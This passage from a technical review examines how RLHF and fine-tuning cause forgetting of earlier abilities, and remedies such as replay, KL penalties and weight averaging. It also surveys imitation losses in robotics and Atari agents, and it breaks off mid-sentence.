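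A low score can also come from a change in answer format. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to reassemble pictures cut into nine shuffled pieces, answering with a list of nine digits. After 200 steps of supervised training on answers alone, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on RefCOCO, a test of locating a described object in a picture, fell from 88.8 to 6.1. Its score on college-level problems fell only from 46.9 to 43.4. On RefCOCO, the model had often switched from the required labeled coordinates to a plain list of numbers, so it may still have been able to find the objects.

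Adding solved examples to the prompt, grading more leniently and reading the responses help to separate the two cases. A drop that appears only without examples still affects users, who seldom supply any, but it calls for a different remedy. Even a drop that persists with examples may not be permanent. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost.

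Loss on held-out pretraining text avoids the problem of answer format, and it is less noisy because every token contributes to it. But because it is an average, it can hide a large increase on a small part of the text. If 1% of the tokens are French and the loss on them rises by 0.5, the overall loss rises by only 0.005. A policy may also behave differently on documents and requests, as InstructGPT's bias scores suggested, so its answers can get worse while its loss on documents stays low. Many developers who start from an open model lack its pretraining data and would have to use a substitute.

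Zhang and colleagues used a related measure that is closer to requests. They sampled the starting model's answers to old tasks and tracked the probability the model assigned to them during training. That probability fell steadily when the model trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It stayed level or rose when the reasoning came from a copy of the model that had been trained with GRPO.

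KL divergence from the starting model is the easiest measure to get, since most RLHF runs already compute it. It shows how far the policy has moved on the training prompts, but not whether any abilities changed or which ones.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this number predicts forgetting regardless of the training algorithm. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They ran dozens of language-model configurations and kept those with the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of existing abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance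 on the new task and left earlier abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing some of those abilities, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

To look for the cause, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct for a digit, so many policies could be perfectly accurate. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting policy gives each of the ten labels a probability of 10%. A policy that gives each even label 20% is always right and has a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, from the starting policy. One that always answers "0" is also always right, but its divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

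The best predictor of how much the network forgot about clothing was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ measured on digits, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the trained one. Across methods, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which the usual RLHF penalty uses, accounted for 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

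A correlation like this might have a hidden cause, so an intervention gives stronger evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the divergence smallest and used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. They also proved, for a simplified class of policies and a reward of 0 or 1, that the policy gradient converges to the perfectly accurate policy nearest the starting policy. Neural networks do not generally belong to that class.

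The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. In their experiments, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their own models, methods and tasks, or about 27% of the variation in a linear fit. A fixed limit on KL would therefore be a poor test. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to exam questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while the same model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. Differences in response length may explain part of this, because divergence is summed over a response's tokens. KL is more useful for comparing runs on the same task.

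### Why reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised training

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on one language model. Chen and colleagues used four, from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each run they trained a model on one of three tasks: IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; or Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average drop in score across five other tests: the two remaining tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. In the supervised runs, the models trained on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

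The table shows the gain on the trained task and the drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method that, unlike GRPO, does not estimate advantages.

| Model | Trained task | Supervised: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
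| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Supervised training produced larger gains than GRPO on IFEval, so the comparison of forgetting on that task is not at equal gains. On MMLU and Countdown, the difference in forgetting is too large for a difference in gains to change the conclusion. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting when the model trained on its own answers, but it also reduced gains on the target task, even with more passes over the data.

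Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data. When they removed the KL penalty from GRPO, the trade-off between target-task gains and forgetting hardly changed, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE also forgot little on MMLU and Countdown, so GRPO's advantage estimate was not essential there. On IFEval, REINFORCE forgot noticeably more than GRPO and gained less, so the advantage estimate may matter for that task.

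Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but there was little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. The two on-policy methods, one that penalized wrong answers and one that ignored them, caused less forgetting than the two that used fixed data.

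Zhang and colleagues go further, saying that the data matter more than the algorithm. Their results support this only in part, because better data removed most of the damage but not all of it. In the picture-puzzle experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the object-location tests fell about 37 points after supervised training on GPT-4o's reasoning, 9 to 10 points after supervised training on reasoning from a GRPO-trained copy, and about 1 point or less after GRPO itself.

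Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, offer a theoretical account of how correct demonstrations can cause errors. In their model, a prompt is a vector $x$, each possible answer is a single token $a$, and the token's score is $\langle w_a,x\rangle$, where $w_a$ is its weight vector. There are two classes of answer, one of which is right for a given prompt, and each contains $M$ tokens that mean the same thing, as "4" and "four" do. With step size $\eta$, supervised training on a demonstration $a^*$ changes the weights by

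$$\Delta w_a=\eta\big(\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]-\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big)x,$$

while an exact policy-gradient step, with reward $R$ and average reward $\bar R$, changes them by

$$\Delta w_a=\eta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big(R(a,x)-\bar R(x)\big)x.$$

If "4" and "four" start equally likely, reinforcement learning treats them identically because both earn the same reward, while supervised training favors whichever one the teacher wrote. Suppose each class has two tokens and the teacher uses one 90% of the time. Besides the change that teaches the right answer, the average update moves the favored token's weights by $0.2\,\eta\mu$ and the other's by $-0.2\,\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average prompt vector of the new task. This raises the favored token's score on any prompt that resembles that average, including any from an old task. If the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other,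 the increase can push the policy toward the wrong class.

Liang and colleagues prove that if a policy starts with no errors on the old task and no preference between equivalent tokens, supervised training causes errors on both tasks for a limited period, while reinforcement learning causes none. If supervised training continues with small enough steps, the errors eventually disappear. The proof assumes that every task follows the same rule for right answers and that the reward does not depend on style, so it does not cover a reward model that scores longer answers higher.

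### Explaining InstructGPT's losses

The kind of reward is one possible explanation for why InstructGPT had large losses in translation and reading comprehension when reinforcement learning forgot so little in other experiments. *RL's Razor*, *Retaining by Doing* and the picture-puzzle experiments used GRPO with an automatic check of correctness, whereas InstructGPT's reward was a learned model of human preferences. A learned reward might keep pushing the policy toward a favored style long after its answers have stopped improving. This is conjecture, because none of these papers trains the same model on the same prompts with both kinds of reward.

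Training on a learned reward doesn't always worsen a model's other abilities, however. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained assistants on a learned reward without mixing in pretraining text. Their small models did much worse than before on a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on average without examples in the prompt, and equally well with them. They warned that research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones.

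Model size cannot fully explain forgetting either. Even OpenAI's largest model got much worse at translation under plain PPO, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama model in *Retaining by Doing* lost at most 1.6 points with GRPO. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated supervised training on the chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the trade-off between new and old abilities stayed the same.

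The choice of benchmarks probably accounts for some of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. Bai and colleagues averaged seven tests, most of them multiple-choice, and none involved translation or finding answers in a passage. Their large models improved on all of them except TriviaQA, which requires a short written answer. But both papers used HellaSwag, and plain PPO lowered GPT-3's score on it while Anthropic's large models improved.

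InstructGPT's largest model lost ability both with and without examples in the prompt, so few-shot testing alone does not explain its losses. Anthropic's results suggest that testing only without examples is risky. RLHF can make a model better at working out what a prompt asks for, and examples provide much of the same information. A zero-shot score could therefore fail to show a loss of the underlying skill if the model also got better at following instructions.

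Longer training has been better tested as an explanation for forgetting, and the evidence is mostly against it. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on the picture puzzles for 27,360 steps with a KL penalty of 0.04. The length they report for one pass over the images implies four images per step. With four responses per image, the policy produced about 438,000 responses, compared with 256,000 in a standard InstructGPT run. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 0 to 75%, and it lost at most 1.3 points on any other benchmark scored as a percentage. So a long run on one narrow, checkable task need not cause much forgetting, though a long run on varied prompts with a learned reward might.

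The starting model may matter too. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* began with instruction-following models, so any ability lost in that earlier training was already missing from the baseline. InstructGPT's baseline was the original GPT-3. This difference doesn't explain the loss at 1.3 billion parameters, because the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began still scored above GPT-3 on two reading tests. Another possibility is that GPT-3 had to change more to become an assistant than an existing assistant does to learn arithmetic puzzles. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the target moved further from the starting policy. Running the same reinforcement learning from a base model and from its instruction-following version would test this on language models.

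Training for reasoning raises the same issue because it can involve long runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The small-scale results are reassuring. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 2,650 steps of GRPO on mathematics changed the IFEval scores of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by +1.8 and −0.1 points, respectively. Supervised training on GPT-4o's mathematical reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 80.6 to 64.4. Developers often put such a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so if a finished reasoning model has lost general abilities, the supervised stage may be responsible. Frontier models are much larger, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL and forgetting remains unknown at that scale.

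### When to add a retention term

These results give little reason to add a retention term by default when a model already follows instructions and trains on a checkable reward. The case for one is stronger with a learned reward, a base model or a small model, but the results conflict enough to make a pilot run worthwhile. The developer should compare several checkpoints from the pilot with the one where reinforcement learning began, testing each with and without examples in the prompt.

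| Result of the pilot run | Add a retention term? |
|---|---|
| A task that matters gets worse by more than the noise, even with examples and lenient grading | Yes, on trial |
| A task gets worse only without examples or under strict grading | No. Correct the answer format through the prompt, the reward or the training data |
| Loss on held-out text rises, but task scores hold | Not yet. Test the skills that appear in the documents where the loss rose most |
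| KL divergence rises, but task scores hold | No. Repeat the tests at later checkpoints |
| The ability was already missing when reinforcement learning began | No. Change the earlier supervised stage |
| Nothing gets worse, but the full run will be much longer | Not yet. Keep testing during the full run |

The developer should test the auxiliary loss by running a second pilot with it added and comparing the two pilots at checkpoints that earn about the same reward. If stopping the first pilot early preserves performance on the other tasks equally well, the run does not need the auxiliary loss.

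## Choosing what to replay, and the alternatives to replay

When a pilot run shows that reinforcement learning damages an ability worth keeping, the developer has to choose the text for the retention term. The usual candidates are the original pretraining corpus, a smaller curated set, data from an earlier fine-tuning stage, and text that the starting model generates. Some methods limit forgetting without replay, and the simplest is to average the weights of the models before and after RLHF.

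### Original pretraining text

Replaying pretraining text exercises the widest range of abilities, including ones that nobody thought to test. Its main drawback is the extra computation, and it can also bring back the corpus's faults, as InstructGPT's truthfulness scores suggest. Developers who start from an open model usually don't have the corpus.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of replay in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a model whose training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens is public. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations, then applied RLHF with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main algorithm was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best response for each, and the model trained on the selected responses with an ordinary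 supervised loss. As the reward rose over ten rounds, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell.

To test replay, Lin and colleagues collected the best responses from the whole RLHF run, then trained the pre-RLHF checkpoint on them with random pretraining text mixed in. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, and the amount of pretraining text ranged from a quarter of that to four times that. They set no separate coefficient for replay, so the amount of pretraining text determined its weight in the loss. Replay beat model averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on commonsense questions and French-to-English translation.

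Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample underrepresented some abilities because it was too small a part of the corpus. Four times 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion, or 0.13% of 1.2 trillion (they give lower figures, 0.01% and 0.03%). But coverage alone is a weak explanation, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If 0.1% of a corpus is French, 1.6 billion random tokens will contain about 1.6 million tokens of French, however large the corpus is. The low share of French is a more plausible explanation, since it limits how much of each update can protect translation, and replaying the entire corpus would not change that share.

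The amount of replay may matter too. Mixing in random pretraining text recovered most of InstructGPT's lost translation ability, but the mix used about 16 tokens of that text for each response token, if both ran to full length, and multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8. Lin and colleagues never went above four to one. Their replay runs also used supervised training on selected responses instead of PPO. The comparison is good evidence that averaging can outperform light replay, but weaker evidence about a mix as heavy as InstructGPT's.

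### Curated examples and earlier fine-tuning data

A developer who knows which abilities matter can replay more text that uses them. If French makes up 0.1% of the corpus and 10% of a curated set, replaying the curated set gives the model a hundred times as much French on average for the same amount of computation. The developer can also leave out false or toxic text. But abilities missing from the set get little protection. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when they chose a separate averaging ratio for each layer to maximize reading comprehension. The resulting model did poorly on commonsense questions.

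The policy might also memorize a small replay set, because the documents repeat. InstructGPT's run used about 2 million documents, so a set of 20,000 would repeat about a hundred times in a run of that length. Tracking the loss on similar documents outside the set would reveal memorization.

Data from an earlier fine-tuning stage mainly protects an assistant's habits, such as following instructions and answering in the expected format. It protects the model's ability to translate only if it includes translation examples. This data is easy to obtain, since the developer often has it already and public instruction datasets can replace it.

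Several published systems compute a loss on such data and call it a pretraining loss. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a safety constraint to RLHF and, following InstructGPT, includes a "PTX" term. It computes this term on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses, because the pretraining data was inaccessible. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also accept images, uses an instruction dataset with images and text for the same reason. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also computes the term on its supervised fine-tuning data. In the notation of the general loss, all three have a demonstration loss, $L_{\text{demo}}$, and no pretraining loss. A "PTX" term in a training report may therefore not protect the same abilities as InstructGPT's mix, depending on which text it covers.

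*Safe RLHF-V* claims the term ensures that reinforcement learning doesn't affect performance on generation tasks. A loss on one instruction dataset can't ensure this, because it directly constrains only responses to instructions like those in the dataset. The term may still be useful when RLHF runs in several rounds. In *Safe RLHF*, the second round's KL penalty uses the first round's policy as its reference model, so small departures can accumulate across rounds. A loss on a fixed dataset trains the policy toward the same responses in every round.

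The formula printed in *Safe RLHF* also lacks the logarithm found in the usual loss, so it averages the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ itself. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, implementing the formula as printed would multiply each response's gradient by the response's own probability. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, that factor is about $8\times10^{-31}$, so the term would have no practical effect. The omission is presumably a misprint, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes the logarithm.

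### Text sampled from the starting model

A developer without the pretraining corpus can have the starting model write the replay text, because pretraining taught it to imitate that corpus. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this in supervised fine-tuning in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They added a replay loss with weight $\lambda$ to the new task's loss and compared two versions. The first was the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. The second was a KL penalty, which compares the trained model's full next-token distribution with that of $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the starting model, at each position in the text.

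If $\pi_0$ wrote the text, the next-token loss and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average, for the same reason that GRPO's KL term acts like a supervised loss on the reference model's tokens. The next-token loss is noisier. Suppose that after some prefix $\pi_0$ gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.2, and a sampled document happens to contain "Lyon". The next-token loss pushes the model toward "Lyon" even if the model has forgotten nothing, and that push cancels only when averaged over many samples. The KL penalty has zero gradient when the model's distribution matches that of $\pi_0$. It requires running a frozen model on the replay text, but an RLHF program with a KL penalty already has one.

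In one experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They used $\lambda=10$ and, to save computation, made the replay batches a quarter the size of the new-task batches. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether they replayed real pretraining text or the model's own samples. The next-token loss did slightly worse. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added weights, the model learned less mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

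In another experiment, closer to most developers' situation, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose pretraining data is not public, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. An instruction-following model may have learned to write only replies, but when given only the marker that opens a document, this one still produced general text, such as the title of a clinical trial and a Python program. They compared these samples with the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, which served as a substitute for Llama's own.

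With the KL penalty, both sources almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the next-token loss, the substitute corpus caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss forced the model to learn a new distribution of text, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same. The KL penalty is therefore the better choice for a developer who borrows another model's corpus. PTX terms on borrowed instruction data could also worsen forgetting, although none of these experiments replayed such data.

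Learning rate was the other main variable. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models to a fixed loss on English text, then fine-tuned them until they reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns. At low rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, so lowering it further lengthened training without benefiting the model. Replay let the model reach the Spanish target quickly at a high rate without the forgetting that rate otherwise caused.

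Replay failed when the model had too little spare capacity. One 6-million-parameter model had trained on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same design trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without that loss. Raising $\lambda$ cannot fix a shortage of capacity, since it only trades performance on the new task for performance on the old one.

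Replay from a starting model is also practical at a much larger scale. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a released model made from Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. The aim was to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and better use of a terminal. The training mixture included 15,000 conversations from Nemotron's original post-training data, 8,200 responses that Nemotron wrote to public chat prompts, and about 2,000 of its reasoning traces. These make up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions in the rest of the mixture are very long.

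Jupiter-N scored 52.7% on a terminal-use test, against 43.6% for Nemotron, and 94.0% on school mathematics, against 93.6%. Drayson trained it for a single pass with LoRA and a low learning rate, which also limit how much a model changes. The scores therefore support the recipe as a whole but don't show how much of the retention came from replay.

### How far the fine-tuning results apply to reinforcement learning

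Neither Marek and colleagues nor Drayson used reinforcement learning, but the reasons to prefer a KL penalty on borrowed text should apply to RLHF too, because the replay gradient at a given set of weights does not depend on which other loss changed those weights. The benefit is likely to be smaller, because reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples often causes little forgetting to begin with, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. The value $\lambda=10$ doesn't carry over, because it balanced the replay loss against a next-token loss, and a reward-driven loss has a different scale.

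The advice on learning rates is the least certain to apply to RLHF. A high rate in reinforcement learning can make training diverge, which is a separate problem from forgetting. Training with InstructGPT's mix stayed stable at higher rates than plain PPO, but InstructGPT did not test whether a high rate with replay produced a better model than a low rate without it.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect replay to act differently in supervised training and reinforcement learning. In its simplified model, the policy divides its probability between an old behavior, with weight $\beta$, and a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives $\beta$ to zero. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from the old behavior, the optimal $\beta$ equals $\lambda$, so 10% replay preserves a weight of 10%. For reinforcement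 learning, the paper analyzes a reverse KL objective, with replay supplying reweighted old samples. Replay then leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it helps by preventing runs of small batches with no old samples, which would act like training on new data alone.

The first result is probably the better guide to a pretraining loss added alongside the reward, because that loss is a supervised term. But that result isn't a rule for choosing the mix, because a language model can respond differently to old and new prompts and so doesn't have to divide a fixed amount of probability between them.

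Even a term that prevents forgetting may not improve the final model. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu et al., 2025) trained a language model on multi-step tasks in which it criticized its own actions in words and revised them. The method prompted the model to revise actions and to write the targets for its own criticism, but trained neither skill directly. In every run, the model's ability to follow these prompts eventually deteriorated until the score fell to zero.

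Hong and colleagues added two losses that penalized KL divergence from the initial model, one for each job. The losses prevented the collapse and allowed longer training. But the extra training did not significantly improve the final score, so their default method omits both losses and stops before the collapse. Their policy learned by imitating its revised actions, so this isn't a direct test of PPO or GRPO either, but it does support comparing a retention term with early stopping.

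### Averaging weights instead of replaying text

Model averaging starts after RLHF has finished. If $\theta_0$ is the set of weights before RLHF and $\theta_{\text{RL}}$ the set after it, the averaged model has weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RL}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, a weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.60 during RLHF becomes 0.52. The method needs no old data and no further training, so the developer can test many values of $\alpha$ after a single run.

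Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other remedies for forgetting, including early stopping, penalties on changes in the weights, LoRA, and distillation from the starting model. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all of them. It also beat the KL penalty in PPO at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Lin and colleagues could not usefully test coefficients below 0.05, because the policy collapsed before it reached its highest reward.

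It is not obvious that a model halfway between two good models should be good at all. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple classifier. Suppose that two models each rely on $n$ features of the input, with $n_o$ features in common, and that each feature is unreliable with probability $p$. If both models choose among the same classes, each has an accuracy of $F((1-p)\sqrt n)$, where $F$ is an increasing function, and their average has an accuracy of

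$$F\!\left((1-p)\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right).$$

If the two models have 20 features each and share 5 of them, the additional factor is $\sqrt{40/25}$, about 1.26. The average is more accurate because it draws on 35 different features, which are less likely to fail together. If the models share all their features, the factor is 1 and averaging doesn't help. In this simplified theory, averaging also doesn't help when the two tasks have no classes in common.

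Translation and scoring well on a reward model are different tasks, but both depend on good representations of words, which the early layers of a language model compute. The theory therefore predicts that averaging should help most in those layers. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and the same pattern appeared in models trained with PPO. This supports the explanation, although the theory analyzes a classifier with independent features, which is very different from a language model.

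They then gave each of the three parts its own ratio while holding the mean ratio fixed. They chose the ratios that maximized the probability of about 2,000 high-reward responses sampled from the RLHF policy, which required no data from the tasks they wanted to protect. This improved the trade-off further. Dividing the model into six or nine parts worked worse than three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

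Lin and colleagues also applied the three-part version to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of responses that GPT-4 rated above its own rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, but no measure got worse.

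They recommend $\alpha=0.2$ and report that it reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Their formula gives the starting weights an 80% share of the average, so it is surprising that the resulting model kept the gains from RLHF. A developer should test values across the range from 0 to 1, and check whether the software applies $\alpha$ to the old model or the new one. A much longer run might move the weights so far that averaging them with the starting weights produces a model that performs badly.

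Averaging is a sensible first remedy because it is easy to try. But it gives little control over which abilities recover, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not eliminate the alignment tax. If an important ability is still below its earlier level after averaging, replaying text that exercises that ability is a more direct remedy.

### Why a replay coefficient doesn't transfer between codebases

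Published coefficients are a poor guide for a developer choosing a starting value for a replay term. InstructGPT's 27.8 and Marek and colleagues' 10 multiply different losses and are balanced against different main losses. Even for the same model and data, a coefficient's effect depends on how the code averages over tokens and combines the two batches, and on how large the rewards are.

Suppose a program averages each loss over its own tokens. The reward-driven gradient has length 0.1, the replay gradient has length 0.04 before weighting, and the coefficient $\gamma$ is 0.5. The weighted replay gradient then has length 0.02, which is 0.2 times that of the reward-driven gradient. The table shows how this ratio changes when one detail of the program changes and $\gamma$ stays at 0.5.

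| Program | Reward-driven gradient | Replay gradient before weighting | Ratio at $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma$ needed for a ratio of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sums the replay loss over each 500-token document, then averages over documents | 0.1 | 20 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Uses rewards and KL penalties four times as large, without normalizing advantages | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
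| Divides both losses by the total number of tokens, with four replay tokens per response token | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

The coefficient needed for the same balance ranges from 0.001 to 2. The formula in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over tokens. Code that follows the formula literally would need a much smaller coefficient than code that averages over tokens.

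Changing the proportion of replay text in a batch changes the weight of the replay term only if the program divides the loss by the total number of tokens. Otherwise, more replay text only reduces noise, as in InstructGPT's experiments. Lin and colleagues controlled the weight only through the amount of replay text.

Normalizing the advantages, as GRPO does, removes most of the effect of reward scale, but it does not keep the ratio constant during training. As the policy improves, more groups of responses receive identical rewards and contribute no reward-driven gradient, so the replay term can make up a larger share of each update even though $\gamma$ has not changed.

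A developer moving to a new codebase can measure the lengths of the two gradients on a few batches from the same checkpoint and choose $\gamma$ to match the earlier ratio. The checkpoint should be from after the policy has begun to move, because a KL penalty on replay text has no gradient at the starting weights. Matching the ratio only gives a starting value, so the developer still needs to do short runs with several coefficients around it, scored on both the reward and the abilities at risk.

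## Behavior cloning terms in robotics and game-playing agents

Researchers in robotics and video games were adding imitation losses to reinforcement learning before anyone applied RLHF to language models. In these fields, a policy maps a state, such as the positions of a robot's joints, to an action, such as a movement. Researchers added these losses to address two different problems.

Demonstrations help with exploration by giving an agent a better starting point than random actions. Engineers often reward an agent only for completing a task, because completion is easy to specify, but an agent that starts with random actions may never complete it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Minecraft, where collecting a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions even when the agent already faces a tree. If the agent attacks half the time at random, its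 chance of success is one in $2^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion.

The other problem is error in value estimates. Many algorithms train a critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy favors actions with high predictions. In offline reinforcement learning, the developer has only a fixed log of past behavior, so the critic is never trained on the results of actions absent from the log. Some of its predictions for those actions are too high, and a policy that maximizes $Q$ will favor the overrated actions. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem extrapolation error. Because an offline agent cannot try these actions and observe their lower rewards, the critic's errors go uncorrected.

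### Demonstrations for tasks that are hard to start

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained agents to play Atari games. Their agents have no separate policy network and usually take the action with the highest $Q$, so the imitation loss acts on the critic:

$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+l(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the critic gives the demonstrator's action a value of 5.0 and two others 4.5 and 3.0. The loss is $5.3-5.0=0.3$, and it reaches zero once the demonstrator's action leads by 0.8. The full loss is

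$$J=J_{DQ}+\lambda_1J_n+\lambda_2J_E+\lambda_3J_{L2}.$$

The first two terms train the critic to predict future reward, looking one step and ten steps ahead, and the last penalizes large weights. Hester and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1 and $\lambda_3$ to $10^{-5}$.

The margin loss also deals with extrapolation error. The one-step target includes the $Q$ value of the highest-valued action in the next state, even if no demonstrator ever took that action there. Without the margin loss, pretraining on demonstrations would spread these unfounded values to earlier states.

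Hester and colleagues used demonstrations from a human who had played each of 42 games between three and twelve times. Their agents trained on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before starting to play. The agents kept the demonstrations in memory permanently, and the margin loss applied only to them. In the first million steps, this method outscored the same kind of agent without demonstrations on 41 games, and the agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The method beat the best demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation fell short of the demonstrator in every game. On the two games where Hester and colleagues compared alternatives, putting the demonstrations into the agent's memory without a supervised loss worked much worse.

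The game Road Runner shows a limit of this kind of loss. Agents typically learn to exploit its scoring in a way that differs greatly from human play. The best human demonstration scored 20,200. The agent trained with demonstrations outscored the agent trained without them for the first 36 million steps, and then the two scored the same. The agent with demonstrations had probably found the exploit too, which would mean that imitating human play at full weight did not prevent this.

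*Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter loss for games or robots with many possible actions. The loss averages over every action that violates the margin, instead of penalizing only the worst one.

### A demonstration weight that decays

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, worked with a simulated hand that has 24 independently moving joints. They collected 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained the policy by behavior cloning before starting reinforcement learning. The cloned policy could often pick up a hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations showed how to hit the nail, but the policy could make little use of that until it could hold the hammer properly. They therefore kept the demonstrations in the policy gradient:

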